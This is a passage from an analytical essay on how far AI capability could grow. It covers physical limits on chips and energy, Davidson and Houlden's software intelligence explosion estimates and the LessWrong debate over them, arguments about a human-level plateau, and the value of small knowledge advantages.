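The figure for chip technology comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A basic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8. Davidson and colleagues round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so they could improve about three-million-fold.

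Epoch AI estimates that only about 200-fold of that is available with the current type of chip. But Landauer's principle applies only when a computer destroys information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, so even this physical limit depends on the method of computing.

Davidson and colleagues base their limit on chip production on electricity use. Data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. That share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of about 300,000-fold. This would take roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so the figure is a physical limit rather than a realistic plan. Collecting all the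 energy the sun emits would raise the limit by another factor of a billion.

Exponential growth could cover even these distances quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Each year, chips improve about 1.5-fold, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, for a combined factor of roughly 11. At tenfold a year, AI developers would use up all 24 orders of magnitude in 24 years, and the rest of the sun's energy would last them only nine more years. They almost certainly couldn't keep up that pace, because factories and power plants take time to build.

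Beyond the solar system, the limit on how fast resources can grow becomes much tighter. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but a civilisation can't reach them faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After a thousand years of expansion at the speed of light, its resources would be growing by only 0.3% a year. They could keep growing for a very long time, so this limit affects the pace of growth far more than the final level.

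### Comparing software with the brain

Physics is much less useful for estimating the limits of software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. OpenAI had not released GPT-6 in February 2025, so they assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which put GPT-6 at 10²⁹ operations. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, people would learn 100,000 times as efficiently as the model, a gap of five orders of magnitude. They add between 4 and 12 more for possible improvements on the brain, which gives a total of 9 to 17, and take the midpoint, 13.

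This comparison leaves out evolution. A baby inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas developers train a model largely from scratch. But the human genome holds only about a billion bits, so a baby can't inherit much detailed knowledge. The brain is still good evidence that far more efficient learning is possible, though how much more efficient is uncertain.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, looks more closely at software. It starts from an AI system that can do all AI research, which they assume takes 10²⁸ operations to train. Human learning would then be about four orders of magnitude more efficient, with a range of two to six. They also list ways learning could be even more efficient than in people.

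| Possible improvement on human learning | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of a given size | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Study only relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 | 300 |
| Escape the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combine the traits of the most able people | 3 | 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 | 30 |
| Better communication than language allows | 3 | 10 |

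The top row has the most detailed reasoning behind it. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. Developers of language models get the most from their computing power with about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable parameter. By that rule, a brain would need about two million times as much data as a person gets, so a much smaller network trained for longer might do equally well. The range is so wide because the rule may not apply to brains.

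The low estimates multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extreme and some of the improvements may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

### How the assumed ceiling affects the forecast

Davidson and Houlden used this range to simulate a software intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the progress made in an average recent year, when both chips and software were improving.

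The ceiling affects their simulation long before the software reaches it. They assume that the returns to research, r, fall by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reach zero at the ceiling. Their median starting value for r is 1.2, and progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, that is after about two orders of magnitude. If r instead stayed near 1.2 until just below the ceiling, progress would accelerate for much longer. They acknowledge that their assumption could be badly wrong in either direction.

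The guess about the ceiling also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden first estimated 1.7, then subtracted 0.5 because they expected software to move closer to its limits before AI took over the research. The size of that deduction depends on the guess that the ceiling is about ten orders of magnitude away.

A LessWrong commenter objected that the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* contains no evidence about where the limits lie, "not even informal argument". The commenter asked why better data should improve learning by at most 300 times, rather than 3,000 or 3 million, when the known laws of physics allow all three.

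Davidson replied that the paper does contain some evidence. Returns may already be too low for a long acceleration, and ten orders of magnitude would be a larger gain than most technologies have achieved. The paper also compares AI with human learning and gives reasons for several of the possible improvements. But he said that some of the numbers were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and he agreed that the uncertainty was wider than the published range. He added stronger warnings to the paper.

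The objection seems right about the upper end of the range, because nothing in the paper rules out a much higher limit. Davidson's comparison with past technologies is also weaker than it looks. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 100, but the possible savings are limited when the goal is a fixed, modest level of performance. Developers may have more room to improve performance with the same computing power. Another commenter noted that the cost of transistors fell by a factor of about 100 million between 1969 and 2005.

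Davidson reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of more than three years hardly changed. The height of the ceiling therefore affects the chance of an extreme acceleration much more than the chance of a moderate one.

These estimates don't measure capability directly. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings only a small, equal gain in what AI can do, even an increase of 24 orders of magnitude could leave AI less far ahead of people than one might expect.

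### The argument for a ceiling near human level

Some people expect AI to level off at about the ability of a human expert. To reach that conclusion from the decline in research productivity, they would need to argue roughly as follows:

1. Research productivity falls as technology advances.
2. It falls because there is a finite level of technology that no amount of research can pass.
3. That level is only slightly above what people have already reached.
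4. The same level limits every possible researcher, including AI.
5. If technology cannot pass that level, an AI system's abilities cannot go far beyond a person's.

The data support the claim that research productivity is falling, but not the claim that progress is near a ceiling. A nearby ceiling would make progress harder in a particular way, and the record of past research is too noisy to show that pattern. The data also can't show that any such ceiling would apply to AI, because people did nearly all the research measured.

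The last step is also doubtful, because the technology level, A, is not the same thing as intelligence. Technology has advanced enormously while the human brain has hardly changed. Even if technology were close to a ceiling, there would be no particular reason to expect the best AI it allowed to stop at the level of a human brain. Chess programs, for example, passed the best human players decades ago.

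The brain also looks far from any physical limit. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson estimated that it performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, several times as many as a current chip but about six orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. The brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and AI developers face neither constraint.

*From AGI to ASI* calls a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. AI can run faster on better chips, and developers can keep adding copies. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion times as many copies as they do today, even if each copy was no more capable than one person.

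Training data gives a better reason to expect a plateau near human level. AI systems learn much of what they know from text that people wrote, and *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but today's systems may get worse if they train on it. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson accepted that his model doesn't deal properly with data and called this one of its biggest weaknesses.

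Developers can avoid this problem in fields such as mathematics, where a system can learn from any solution that a computer confirms, even one that no person has found. Ord thinks that AI may level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited effective compute. This would leave AI far above people in some fields and close to them in others. We could test for such a plateau by tracking AI's progress on work that is hard to check, but not by counting the researchers needed to double chip density.

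Current AI may have weaknesses that more computing power won't fix. *From AGI to ASI* mentions trouble with learning continuously, planning reliably and handling very long tasks. It suggests that the present approach might still be enough to reach superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out a fundamental flaw. Such a flaw would put a ceiling on one type of algorithm, and researchers could get past it by finding a better one.

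### What knowledge is worth

A limit on what anyone can know is different from a limit on the advantage that knowledge gives. The game with 20 counters has only one rule to learn, but a second player who knows it always wins. A six-digit code contains very little information, but it can open a safe. An AI system that knew only slightly more than people could have a large advantage if the extra knowledge was important enough.

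A field can also have endless things left to discover but very little practical advantage left to gain. Mathematicians could prove theorems forever without finding a way to win at noughts and crosses against a player who makes no mistakes. Better weather measurements keep adding to what meteorologists know, but each extra day of forecast takes more resources than the last.

A small improvement near a ceiling can turn a useless system into a valuable one. Suppose a job has a thousand steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one job in 23,000. At 99.99%, it will finish about nine jobs in ten, even though its accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point and can never rise much further.

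In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that large gaps in cognitive ability bring large gaps in the power to shape the world. A technique that relies on the relationship between temperature and pressure can look like magic to people who don't yet know about that relationship. He thinks the gap between people and chimpanzees is of the same kind but much larger.

These examples show that understanding more than others can be a very large advantage, but they don't show how much AI would gain by going a given distance beyond people. That depends on the task and on what everyone else knows. For example, the rule for the 20 counters guarantees the second player a win only until the first player learns it too and refuses to go first.
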